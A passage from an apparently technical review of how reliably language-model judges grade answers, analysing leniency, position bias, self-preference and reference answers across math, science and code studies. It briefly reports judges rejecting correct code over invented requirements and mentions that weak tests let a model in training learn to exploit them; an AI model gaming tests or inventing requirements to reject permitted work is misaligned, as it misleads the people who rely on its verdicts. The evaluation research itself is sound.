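| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 34% | 3.1 | −1.1 |

All six judges lean towards acceptance, as Thakur and colleagues concluded. But humans marked about 70% of the answers correct, and with that share a judge as able as GPT-4 Turbo would do best with a criterion (c) of about −0.3. GPT-4 Turbo's actual criterion was close to that. Llama 2 70B was far more lenient than the share of correct answers could justify.

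The two models lead to different conclusions about what was wrong with Llama 2 70B. It was much less able than GPT-4 Turbo according to P_c, but equally able and far too ready to accept answers according to d′. The d′ estimate is shaky because Llama's acceptance rate for correct answers was so close to 100%. The two measures also differ in the earlier worked example, where changing the acceptance rates from 95% and 40% to 83% and 17% leaves d′ unchanged but raises P_c from 0.55 to 0.66. An experimenter could test the models by making a judge stricter in several steps. The gap between the two acceptance rates should stay constant if the guessing model is right, while d′ should stay constant if signal detection theory is right.

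The table omits the other five judges because their published estimates don't fit the scores reported in the same study. JudgeLM-7B, which was specially trained for grading, has a published P_+ of only 0.19, which would make it the one strict judge. Its published estimates imply that it accepted about 54% of all answers, but it accepted 74.5%, more than the human graders did. For the other four judges, the discrepancy is between about 5 and 13 percentage points.

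The errors don't look like random guesses either, because they vary with the type of wrong answer. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type and found that GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of those naming the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of incomplete ones. Llama 3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively. A judge that accepts incomplete answers may be applying a looser definition of "correct", which is a kind of leniency, but a clearer instruction might remove it.

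Some judges also accepted answers that said only "Yes" or "Sure", and Llama 2 70B did so especially often. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an irrelevant reply may grade the reference answer instead. If so, the cause would be confusion about the task, which neither model represents.

### Removing the effect of position

When a judge compares two answers, it may favor one because of its position. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to be tricky for judges. The swap changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from four MiniMax models. The more accurate of the eight judges changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.96), but all of them changed some.

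Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders distinguishes a preference for one answer from position bias. Usami and colleagues did this with 60 pairs of equally good answers that were worded differently.

| Judge | Chose the same answer both times | Chose the same position both times | Chose a winner in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 |
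| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 |

Llama and Qwen2.5-14B almost always picked a winner when a tie was correct, so a single error rate would make them look alike. But Llama nearly always chose by position, while almost half of Qwen2.5-14B's choices depended on something in the answers. All three judges called a tie when given two identical, non-blank answers, so testing only with such pairs would have missed the problem.

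Grading each answer by itself prevents the judge from favoring an answer because it appears first or second. It also lets researchers measure leniency directly, which they can't do when the judge chooses between two answers.

Even when a judge grades a single answer, the order of the references in the prompt can affect its verdict. Thakur and colleagues reordered the references and found that judges were more likely to accept an answer if the matching one came early. Llama 2 7B, for instance, changed its verdict on "Granite City" as a nickname for Aberdeen when only the order of the accepted names changed. Larger judges were more consistent. Shuffling the references, or giving only one, controls for this effect.

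### Separating self-preference from shared mistakes

Judges often favour their own answers, but a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to test whether the answers that judges favoured were correct. The questions came from MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

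Much of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in pairs with exactly one right answer, its answer was right 97.3% of the time on MATH500, 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on MBPP+. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks.

When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own in 86.2% of cases on MATH500, 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% on MBPP+. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 32.7%, 30.1% and 44.4%. Chen and colleagues concluded that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to favour their own answers when they are wrong.

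The 86.2% needs some caution because it gives equal weight to each of the seven other models. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. Most of those five are weak models that would rarely solve a problem Qwen2.5-72B had failed, so their figures probably rest on very few pairs.

A model that believes a wrong answer when it solves a problem will probably believe it again when it judges, whoever wrote it, so a vote for its own wrong answer may not show self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the right answer on the other side the same. They measured self-preference as the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer minus the probability that it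 votes for the other model's.

| Judge | MATH500: vote for own wrong answer | Excess (percentage points) | MMLU: vote for own wrong answer | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 9.4 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | 1.4 | 43.2% | 0.9 |

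On MATH500, seven of the eleven judges had a negative excess, meaning they voted for another model's mistake at least as readily as for their own. Across all the experiments Roytburg and colleagues repeated, which included summaries and translations as well as checkable questions, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Limiting the replacements to answers with the same mistake gave similar but less precise results.

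Some self-preference remained. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges had a statistically significant excess, and the larger Qwen models had one on most tasks. A few of these results come from small samples, such as the 20 MATH500 problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong. All the judges in both studies are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The control also casts doubt on reasoning as a remedy for self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. On MATH500, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, reasoning reduced self-preference for some judges but raised it for several Qwen models and on MMLU as a whole. Reasoning probably helps a judge notice that an answer is wrong, whoever wrote it, which lowers the rate Chen and colleagues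 measured.

The same logic applies when judges grade answers one at a time. Every judge should grade every writer's wrong answers, as in this invented example.

| | Wrong answers by model A | Wrong answers by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 50% | 40% |
| Judge B accepts | 30% | 20% |

Judges A and B both accept wrong answers written by model A 10 points more often than those written by model B, so A's mistakes are probably more convincing, and judge A's higher acceptance of its own is probably not self-preference. Judge A also accepts wrong answers from either writer 20 points more often than judge B does, and correct answers would be needed to tell whether it is more lenient or less able. Self-preference would appear as an extra rise in acceptance when the judge and writer are the same model, for example if judge B accepted 20% of A's wrong answers and 30% of its own.

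Researchers can look for inability more directly by having each judge answer the questions itself, because a judge that cannot solve a problem has less to check an answer against.

### Whether training makes judges lenient

Developers train chat models to be helpful, partly on ratings from people, who may reward agreement. This training may plausibly also make a model too ready to approve the answers it grades. To show this, researchers would need to have a base model, which has learned only to continue text, grade a fixed set of correct and wrong answers, and then have the same model grade them again after its training as an assistant. If c fell while d′ stayed the same or rose, the assistant training would have made the model more lenient. Repeating the test after each stage of that training could show whether the change came from learning to follow instructions or from learning to please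 people.

A limited search found no published comparison of this kind. The nearest is *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which used base and assistant versions of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B as judges. The judges predicted whether reviewers accepted a paper, whether a public comment on a proposed rule received a response, and how many upvotes a piece of creative writing got. Assistant training improved Gemma's predictive scores on the three tasks by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.07, and Llama's by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.00. These scores don't measure how readily a judge accepts a wrong answer.

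Other studies leave the same gap. Thakur and colleagues tested only instruction-trained models as LLM judges and used base models only to write answers. Chen and colleagues named post-training as a possible cause of self-preference but did not test it. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training on human approval, but those models wrote answers for people to judge.

The missing experiment would be hard to run because base models often make poor judges. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* describes a base judge that scored every item alike, so most changes to its prompt had no effect. Such a judge has a d′ near zero, and its c may reflect only which word it tends to produce. Experimenters could first give the base model several graded examples, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and then compare the probabilities it assigns to "correct"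 and "incorrect" instead of using a written verdict. They would need to give the assistant version the same examples, since a different prompt could move the threshold by itself.

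## Wrong answers in mathematics and quantitative science

A false-acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the judge saw the reference answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured how much the reference matters by having three judges grade the same answers with and without it.

### Questions about solar cells with computed answers

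The questions concern perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials instead of silicon to absorb light. Han and colleagues used templates to write 755 questions about records of 45,441 experimental devices from the published literature. The questions covered, for example, what efficiency one paper reported, how many papers met some condition, what the median was for a group of devices, or how a value changed over several years. A database query then computed each answer from the records, which gave exact answers even where checking by hand would be impractical, such as a median over hundreds of papers.

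The rule for a correct answer depended on the type of question. A value from a single paper had to be within 1% of the computed value (or within 0.05 percentage points, for small values), and a median within 5%. Counts had to match exactly. An answer giving a highest value also had to cite the right paper. Comparisons and trends needed the right direction and a size within 25%.

Qwen3-14B, an open model, answered every question six times: once from memory, four times with passages from different text-search methods, and once with both text search and permission to query the database. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B itself. The table gives their published error rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

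| Judge | What it saw besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | about 5 | about 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 2.2 | 0.1 |
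| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.6 | −0.5 |

(In every row, the two rates reproduce the share of answers that the judge accepted to within 0.1 percentage points, so the published figures are consistent with each other.)

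Taking away the reference mainly made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Opus went from almost no errors to accepting one wrong answer in nine and rejecting nearly a third of the correct ones, while its criterion hardly changed. Qwen3-14B could barely tell right from wrong. A program that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time, because that share of the answers was wrong. Without the reference, both Qwen models were less accurate than that, and Opus, at 84.9%, was only about five points more accurate.

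The two Qwen models differ mostly in leniency. Qwen3-8B accepted more wrong answers than Qwen3-14B but rejected fewer correct ones, both with the reference and when the models saw only the question and answer. Its d′ was slightly higher in both cases. This difference in d′ is too small to show that the smaller model is the better judge, but its higher false-acceptance rate is not evidence of lower ability.

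The retrieved material hardly helped Opus. It consisted of at most eight passages, about 2,400 words in all, which is too little to confirm a median over hundreds of papers. With the same material, Qwen3-8B's false-acceptance rate fell from 58.0% to 25.6%, mostly because the model applied a stricter threshold. It also rejected twice as many correct answers as before, and its d′ rose only from 0.6 to 0.8.

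Opus also accepted wrong answers to questions about a single paper: 35.0% of them when it saw only the question and answer, and 30.0% when it also had the retrieved passages. A paper on solar cells usually reports many devices, including control cells and early versions. If an answer gives an efficiency of 16.5%, that number may well appear in the paper but belong to a control cell instead of the best cell. On comparisons and trends, Opus's verdicts agreed with the computed answers hardly more often than chance.

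Part of the gap between the conditions may come from the marking rules, which the judges saw only together with the reference. A judge without these rules might reasonably accept a median that is 6% off, or the right record efficiency credited to the wrong paper, and each would count as a false acceptance. The comparison between models is also imperfect because Opus graded answers in batches of 10 or 25, and the Qwen models ran in a compressed form that fits on one graphics card.

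Some of the records used to compute the answers were misleading. Han and colleagues found 13 records with implausibly high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers that tested cells under indoor or dim light. Six of the 755 answers relied on these records, and leaving those six questions out changed the results very little.

### Wrong answers taken from a database

Opus accepted 11.1% of wrong answers on average, but the rate varied widely by source. When it saw only the question and answer, it accepted between 6% and 11% of the wrong answers from text search, but 46.6% of those from database queries. The database answers made up about a tenth of all wrong answers but about two-fifths of Opus's false acceptances.

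Under the same instructions, Opus evidently used a lenient criterion for database answers and a strict one for answers from the other five sources. Of the database answers, 52.6% were correct and Opus accepted 66.4%, so it must have accepted about 84% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of 1.1 and a c of −0.5. For the other five sources together, the published totals imply that it accepted about 58% of the correct answers and 7% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 0.6.

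Some of this leniency was reasonable, because the database answers were right far more often than the others. Between 13.6% and 19.6% of the answers from text search were correct, and only 4.2% of those from memory alone. But even if 52.6% of the answers a judge sees are right, the best criterion would have been about −0.1. Opus did not know where an answer came from, but it could have noticed a pattern because nearly every batch contained answers from a single source.

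When Han and colleagues showed Opus the database queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong database answers instead of 46.6%. It now caught some errors in the queries, such as calculating a mean where the question asked for a median, and mixing lead-free tin cells with cells made from a tin–lead alloy. With the reference answer, the rate fell to 0.8%.

The Qwen judges had a different weakness. Without the reference or the retrieved material, Qwen3-14B accepted 53.9% of the wrong database answers and 67.9% of the wrong answers from memory, the least accurate source. Qwen3-8B accepted 72.3% and 91.3%, respectively. Qwen3-14B had written all of these answers, so it was judging its answers from memory with the same knowledge that produced them, and Qwen3-8B may have learned many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would explain the pattern just as well as self-preference would.

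### Mathematics answers graded against a reference

Comparing a final answer with a reference is a nearly solved problem for a strong judge, at least when the answer is a whole number. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade models' answers to mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. GPT-5 was given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the model's final answer was equivalent to it.

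To check GPT-5's judgments, Park and colleagues wrote matching rules for the 227 questions with whole-number answers. The rules found a final answer in 70,431 of 95,072 attempts, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 99.31% of those. In 351 cases (0.50%) GPT-5 accepted an answer that the rules rejected, and in 132 cases (0.19%) it rejected an answer that the rules accepted.

The 0.50% is a share of all attempts, including correct ones, so it is not a false-acceptance rate. If half the attempts were wrong, the false-acceptance rate would be 1.0%, and if a tenth were wrong, it would be 5%.

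But the rules were probably wrong in most of these disagreements. When an attempt put its answer in a box or consisted of nothing but the answer, GPT-5 and the rules disagreed in only 20 of 44,982 cases. The other 463 came from attempts where a rule used a heuristic to pick out the final answer, and it typically picked a number from the middle of the working. A number picked by mistake will rarely equal the reference, so this error usually makes a correct answer look wrong and GPT-5 look lenient. That could explain why more verdicts appeared lenient than strict.

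The check leaves out the cases where an LLM judge is most useful. The rules could not find an answer in about a quarter of the attempts, and 112 of the exam questions have answers that are not whole numbers, mostly fractions or formulas. GPT-5 may make more mistakes in these cases, since it has to recognise different ways of writing the same answer.

Smaller judges make more errors even with the reference. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the reference and a solution by either Qwen2.5-32B or Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the judges, so it also graded its own solutions. For the mathematics questions, the reference included worked steps. The most accurate judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right in 89.55%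 of its verdicts. For the three best judges, 60% to 65% of errors were false acceptances.

That is again not a false-acceptance rate, because it divides the accepted wrong answers by the judge's errors. To convert it, one needs the share of answers that were wrong:

false-acceptance rate = (share of errors that are false acceptances × judge's error rate) / share of answers that are wrong

Phi-4's error rate was 10.45%. With the same split of errors, its false-acceptance rate would have been about 13% if half of the answers had been wrong, and between 31% and 34% if only a fifth had been wrong.

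For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the published figures allow a tighter estimate. The two models that wrote the solutions got 95.45% and 82.49% of the problems right, so about 11% of the answers were wrong. Phi-4 erred on 1.55% of its verdicts. It therefore accepted at most about 14% of the wrong answers, which assumes that every error was a false acceptance. With the 60–65% split, it would have accepted 8% or 9%. Some of these errors may not be real, because Laddha and colleagues' program counted a solution as wrong whenever it could not find the final answer, even if Phi-4 found the answer and correctly accepted it.

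Longer reasoning did not reliably help the small judges in mathematics. Laddha and colleagues compared one-word verdicts with verdicts given after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Of the 13 judges that could do both, 8 were more accurate on mathematics when they gave one-word verdicts. On GSM-Plus, a set of variations on GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it reasoned first. Its new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the working and overlooked the final answer, although its prompt included the reference. The one-word prompt also told the judges to look only at the final answer, so that instruction may explain part of the difference.

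Instructions about leniency affected some judges much more than others. A prompt that told the judge to give partial credit and forgive small errors lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's one-word verdicts from 86.8% to 76.6% across the eight sets. Laddha and colleagues found that Llama had begun to accept wrong solutions with plausible working, which suggests it had become more lenient rather than less able. Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed by 0.1 percentage points.

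Researchers sometimes choose a different judge for numerical answers. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, graded most of their experiments with Gemma-2-27B but used Gemini 1.5 Pro for GSM8K because it was noticeably better at evaluating numbers. A judge that does well on factual answers may therefore need a separate check on numerical ones.

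### Two wrong answers and no reference

In an older paper, *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. The judges had no reference answer and no guarantee that either solution was right. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. When both solutions were wrong, any verdict except "neither" accepted at least one wrong answer.

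The best judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct. Pairs in which both were wrong were the hardest, even though one faulty step is enough to show that a solution is wrong. A problem that two models have both failed is probably difficult, so the judge may fail it too.

Overall accuracy also fell as the problems became harder. Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest judge on average, was right on 90.1% of pairs from GSM8K, 74.5% from AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra problems) and 61.2% from MATH (competition problems). All of these judges are two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models perform.

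Stephan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate on pairs of solutions written by better models. This is largely because both solutions in these pairs were more often correct, and judges are most accurate when both are correct. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore rise when a better model writes the answers, even if the judge accepts a larger share of the wrong ones.

### Why stronger writers' mistakes are harder to catch

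Most of the evidence that judges are more likely to accept a stronger model's mistakes comes from judges without a reference answer. In the study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier's false-acceptance rate rose from 32% for a weak model's mistakes to 83% for a stronger model's. Stephan and colleagues tested judges on pairs of solutions in which exactly one was correct. Judges often did well when the better model had written the correct solution, with Llama 3.1 70B sometimes coming close to 100% accuracy, but accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model had written it.

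One explanation is that strong models make their mistakes on harder questions. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. Two models each answer 100 questions of both kinds.

| | Easy questions missed | Hard questions missed | Wrong answers accepted | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80 | 90 | 62 of 170 | 36% |
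| Stronger model | 10 | 40 | 25 of 50 | 50% |

The rate rises by 14 points although the stronger model's mistakes are no more convincing than the weaker model's on any given question.

Weak and strong models may also make different kinds of mistakes. A weak model often makes a slip that a judge can find by checking one line, such as an arithmetic error or a result that contradicts an earlier step. A stronger model is more likely to misread a condition at the start and then calculate correctly from there. Each step follows from the one before, so a judge will miss the error unless it checks whether the solution answers the original question.

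A judge may also make the same mistake as the stronger model. If both have learned the same misconception or are misled by the same feature of a question, the judge will reach the same wrong answer when it works the problem out. This would help explain Stephan and colleagues' result. Questions that a weak model gets right and a strong model gets wrong are unusual, and many of them may be questions that mislead strong models, including the judge.

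Stephan and colleagues favour another explanation, that better models write more convincingly and the judges respond to their style. They could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' decisions from simple features of the language, such as sequences of nouns and verbs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because style can reveal which model wrote a solution, and the better model is usually right. A judge that checked only the mathematics would therefore favour the better model most of the time, and its decisions would also be partly predictable from style.

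Errors in the answer key can add to the effect, since they account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by comparing wrong answers to the same questions. If a judge accepts the stronger model's mistakes more often on questions that both models missed, the difficulty of the questions can't be the reason. Comparing only cases where both models gave the same wrong final answer would also remove most of the effect of shared beliefs about the result, leaving the working and the style as possible explanations. Wen and colleagues used the first control with human raters, who still accepted far more wrong answers after the model had been trained on human approval, so the answers themselves had become more convincing, at least in that experiment.

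Giving the judge a reference answer should remove most of the problem when the task has a single final answer, because a judge that can compare 418 with 408 doesn't need to find the mistake in the working. Opus's false-acceptance rate for database answers fits this. It was 46.6% without the reference or the queries and 0.8% with the reference.

### Artificially corrupted answers

Researchers can also create wrong answers by altering correct ones, instead of collecting a model's natural mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's example of a strict judge, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, comes from a test of this kind. It accepted 2.0% of the corrupted answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 2.3 and a c of 0.9. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, it would have accepted about 12% of the corrupted answers and rejected about 12% of the correct ones. Its low false-acceptance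 rate is therefore largely due to its strictness.

Corrupted answers are useful in experiments because the researcher knows what each error is and where it occurs. The original and the corrupted version can share the same question, length and style, so a difference in acceptance must come from the change. A researcher can also vary the size of an error to find out how large it must be for the judge to detect it, or create a thousand examples of a mistake that models rarely make.

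The disadvantage is that a corrupted answer may be wrong in an unusual way. For example, two solutions to 17 × 24 might both give the wrong answer 418. In the first, a model correctly calculates 17 × 20 = 340 but miscalculates 17 × 4 as 78 before adding the two. In the second, the working correctly reaches 340 + 68 = 408, but a researcher has changed the final answer to 418. To reject the first solution, the judge must notice that 17 × 4 is 68. It can reject the second without doing any arithmetic, because the last line contradicts the one before it.

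A low false-acceptance rate on answers like the second one may therefore show only that the judge detects contradictions. The rate on natural mistakes need not be higher, though. A student's working sometimes misled Laddha and colleagues' small judges, and a judge with that weakness might accept the second solution because nearly all of its working is right. Some natural mistakes are also so crude that any judge would catch them.

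Corrupting a correct answer does not always make it wrong. Changing 1/2 to 2/4 leaves the answer correct, and changing a number in a side remark may not affect the result. Unless someone checks the altered answers, these cases will count as false acceptances even though the judge was right to accept them. A judge trained on corrupted answers may also have learned to recognise traces of the method used to make them. It could then do very well on new examples made in the same way and still miss ordinary mistakes.

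To compare the two kinds of wrong answer directly, a researcher can collect natural mistakes first, then create a corrupted solution to each question with the same wrong final answer. A judge that rejects the corrupted solutions but accepts the natural ones is probably relying on contradictions in the text. If the prompt includes the reference and tells the judge to consider only the final answer, the judge should treat both kinds alike. Any remaining difference would show how much the working still influences its verdict.

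## Wrong code and wrong feedback on code

Researchers can usually find out whether a program is correct by running it on a test suite, which compares the program's output for each input with the expected output. In the studies below, the judge could not run anything. It had to work out from the task and the code what the program would do, and the researchers compared its verdict with the known result.

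A program that fails even one correct test is wrong, but weak tests let some broken programs pass. When a judge rejects a program for a bug the tests missed, it appears to have rejected correct code, which raises its measured false-rejection rate.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked their tests before relying on them. They started with CoderEval, a set of 230 Java and 230 Python tasks, and dropped 59 tasks whose own reference solutions failed. They then submitted functions that did nothing or only returned a fixed value such as zero. These passed every test for 26 of the 210 remaining Java tasks and 1 of the 191 Python tasks, so the researchers dropped those too. (Weak tests do more harm in training, where a model can learn to exploit them.)

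### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five judges on more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (40 algorithms with known bugs). For each task, a judge saw the benchmark's correct solution and, separately, a version containing a bug. The shortest of three prompts asked only whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked a judge that answered "no" to explain why and then correct the program.

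Each cell in the next table shows the percentage of wrong programs accepted, followed by the percentage of correct programs rejected.

| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 2.4 / 26.2 | 0.0 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 3.7 / 35.9 | 0.0 / 74.1 | near 0 / 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval | 2.4 / 26.2 | 1.2 / 34.1 | 0.6 / 36.0 |
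| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 6.6 / 58.5 | 6.9 / 55.7 | 5.4 / 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 8.5 / 25.6 | 7.3 / 23.2 | 5.5 / 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 10.3 / 34.7 | 11.1 / 35.1 | 7.7 / 39.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | HumanEval | 6.7 / 35.9 | 14.6 / 31.1 | 4.9 / 48.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | MBPP | 5.3 / 60.9 | 7.1 / 47.8 | 4.3 / 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 17.1 / 57.3 | 6.7 / 86.6 | 6.1 / 84.1 |
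| Llama 3.1 8B | MBPP | 3.6 / 74.7 | 0.4 / 91.9 | 1.9 / 88.2 |

On these two benchmarks, every judge's false-rejection rate was at least twice its false-acceptance rate, whatever the prompt. False acceptances were more common on QuixBugs. With the shortest prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones, so it could barely tell them apart. But with only 40 programs of each kind, one verdict changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

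The longer prompts made GPT-4o much stricter. After the usual correction for rates of zero, its criterion (c) on HumanEval rose from 0.6 to 1.5 and then 1.7, while d′ fell from 2.6 to 2.5 and then 2.1. On MBPP, the longest prompt prevented almost all of the 19 false acceptances that GPT-4o made with the shortest, but false rejections rose from 184 to 451.

The effect on the other judges is less certain. Mistral became more lenient on both benchmarks when it had to explain its verdict. Jin and Chen also report a second set of results for the longest prompt, in which Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 36.0%, and Gemini rejected 25.0% instead of 34.1%. Gemini's 25.0% is close to the 25.6% it rejected with the shortest prompt, so the longest prompt had no visible effect on it in the second set. GPT-4o still rejected 70.7%.

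Jin and Chen think their results conflict with the usual finding that reasoning improves accuracy. But their longer prompts asked for the verdict first, so the judge answered before it wrote any explanation. The longest prompt also asked for more work only after a "no", which may have suggested that the program had a fault to fix.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested prompts that put the analysis first. One prompt told the judge to summarise what the program should do, then what it did, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4% with the simple question. On MBPP, acceptance rose only from 63.7% to 68.9%. The study contained no wrong programs, so a judge that had merely become more lenient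 would have shown the same improvement.

In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the explanations judges gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the judge claimed an error in the logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14.1%, the judge invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "at most", and in 11.7% it misread the task. Judges rarely complained about speed or style.

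When judges correctly rejected buggy programs, their explanations identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the judge and benchmark. (GPT-4o compared the explanations with the actual bugs, so these figures may contain errors.) Some of the low false-acceptance rates may therefore reflect a general tendency to reject code more than an ability to find bugs.

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen run the original program and the judge's proposed fix. If the original passes the tests and the fix either behaves identically or fails, they change the judge's "no" to a "yes". This cut the average false-rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but slightly increased false acceptances for most judges. The procedure relies partly on the benchmark's own tests, and people who have good tests have little need for a judge.

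### Errors in both directions

Crupi and colleagues had eight judges grade 2,686 functions, including CoderEval's human-written solutions and the judges' own attempts. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, those rates were 35% and 54%. It was therefore slightly lenient in Java (c = −0.3) and slightly strict in Python (c = 0.2). Its main weakness was in telling correct functions from wrong ones, with a d′ of only 0.6 in Java and 0.3 in Python. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 79% of the wrong Java functions and 82% of the correct ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information about whether the code was correct.

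Some functions call code from other files, which the judges could not see. Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis with self-contained functions only, and the judges did no better.

Crupi and colleagues then examined 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections by each judge. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge had missed a bug, such as a missing check the task explicitly required. In 32%, it did not recognize that the function needed code from elsewhere in the project. In 27%, the description was ambiguous and the tests required something the judge could not have inferred. The researchers do not regard these last cases as real failures of the judge, so the measured false-acceptance rates are somewhat too high.

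In 33% of the false rejections, the judge relied on something it had made up, such as a faulty line that was not in the function. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood a line in the function. In a few cases the judge was right, and a broken function had passed the tests. Because each judge contributed the same number of cases, these percentages describe a mixture of strong and weak judges.

Crupi and colleagues report that all eight judges also underrated human-written code. Their measure subtracts the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that the judge accepted. Every human-written function had passed, so any mistake by a judge would count as underrating. But GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions, so it rejected correct functions more often when humans had written them than when models had. The researchers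 suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. Difficulty could also explain the gap, because the human solutions cover every task, while the correct model-written functions cover only the tasks that at least one model solved.

### Feedback on students' programs

Judges were much more lenient in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback. The study used 366 incorrect programs that high-school students wrote for 69 Python assignments. Fourteen models each corrected the programs and wrote comments explaining the mistakes, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid.

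The labels in this study are human annotations of the comments, because tests can show that a student's program fails but can't check a written explanation of why. Experts labelled 5,973 comments by six of the models and found 453 invalid. Of these, 362 gave incorrect advice and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

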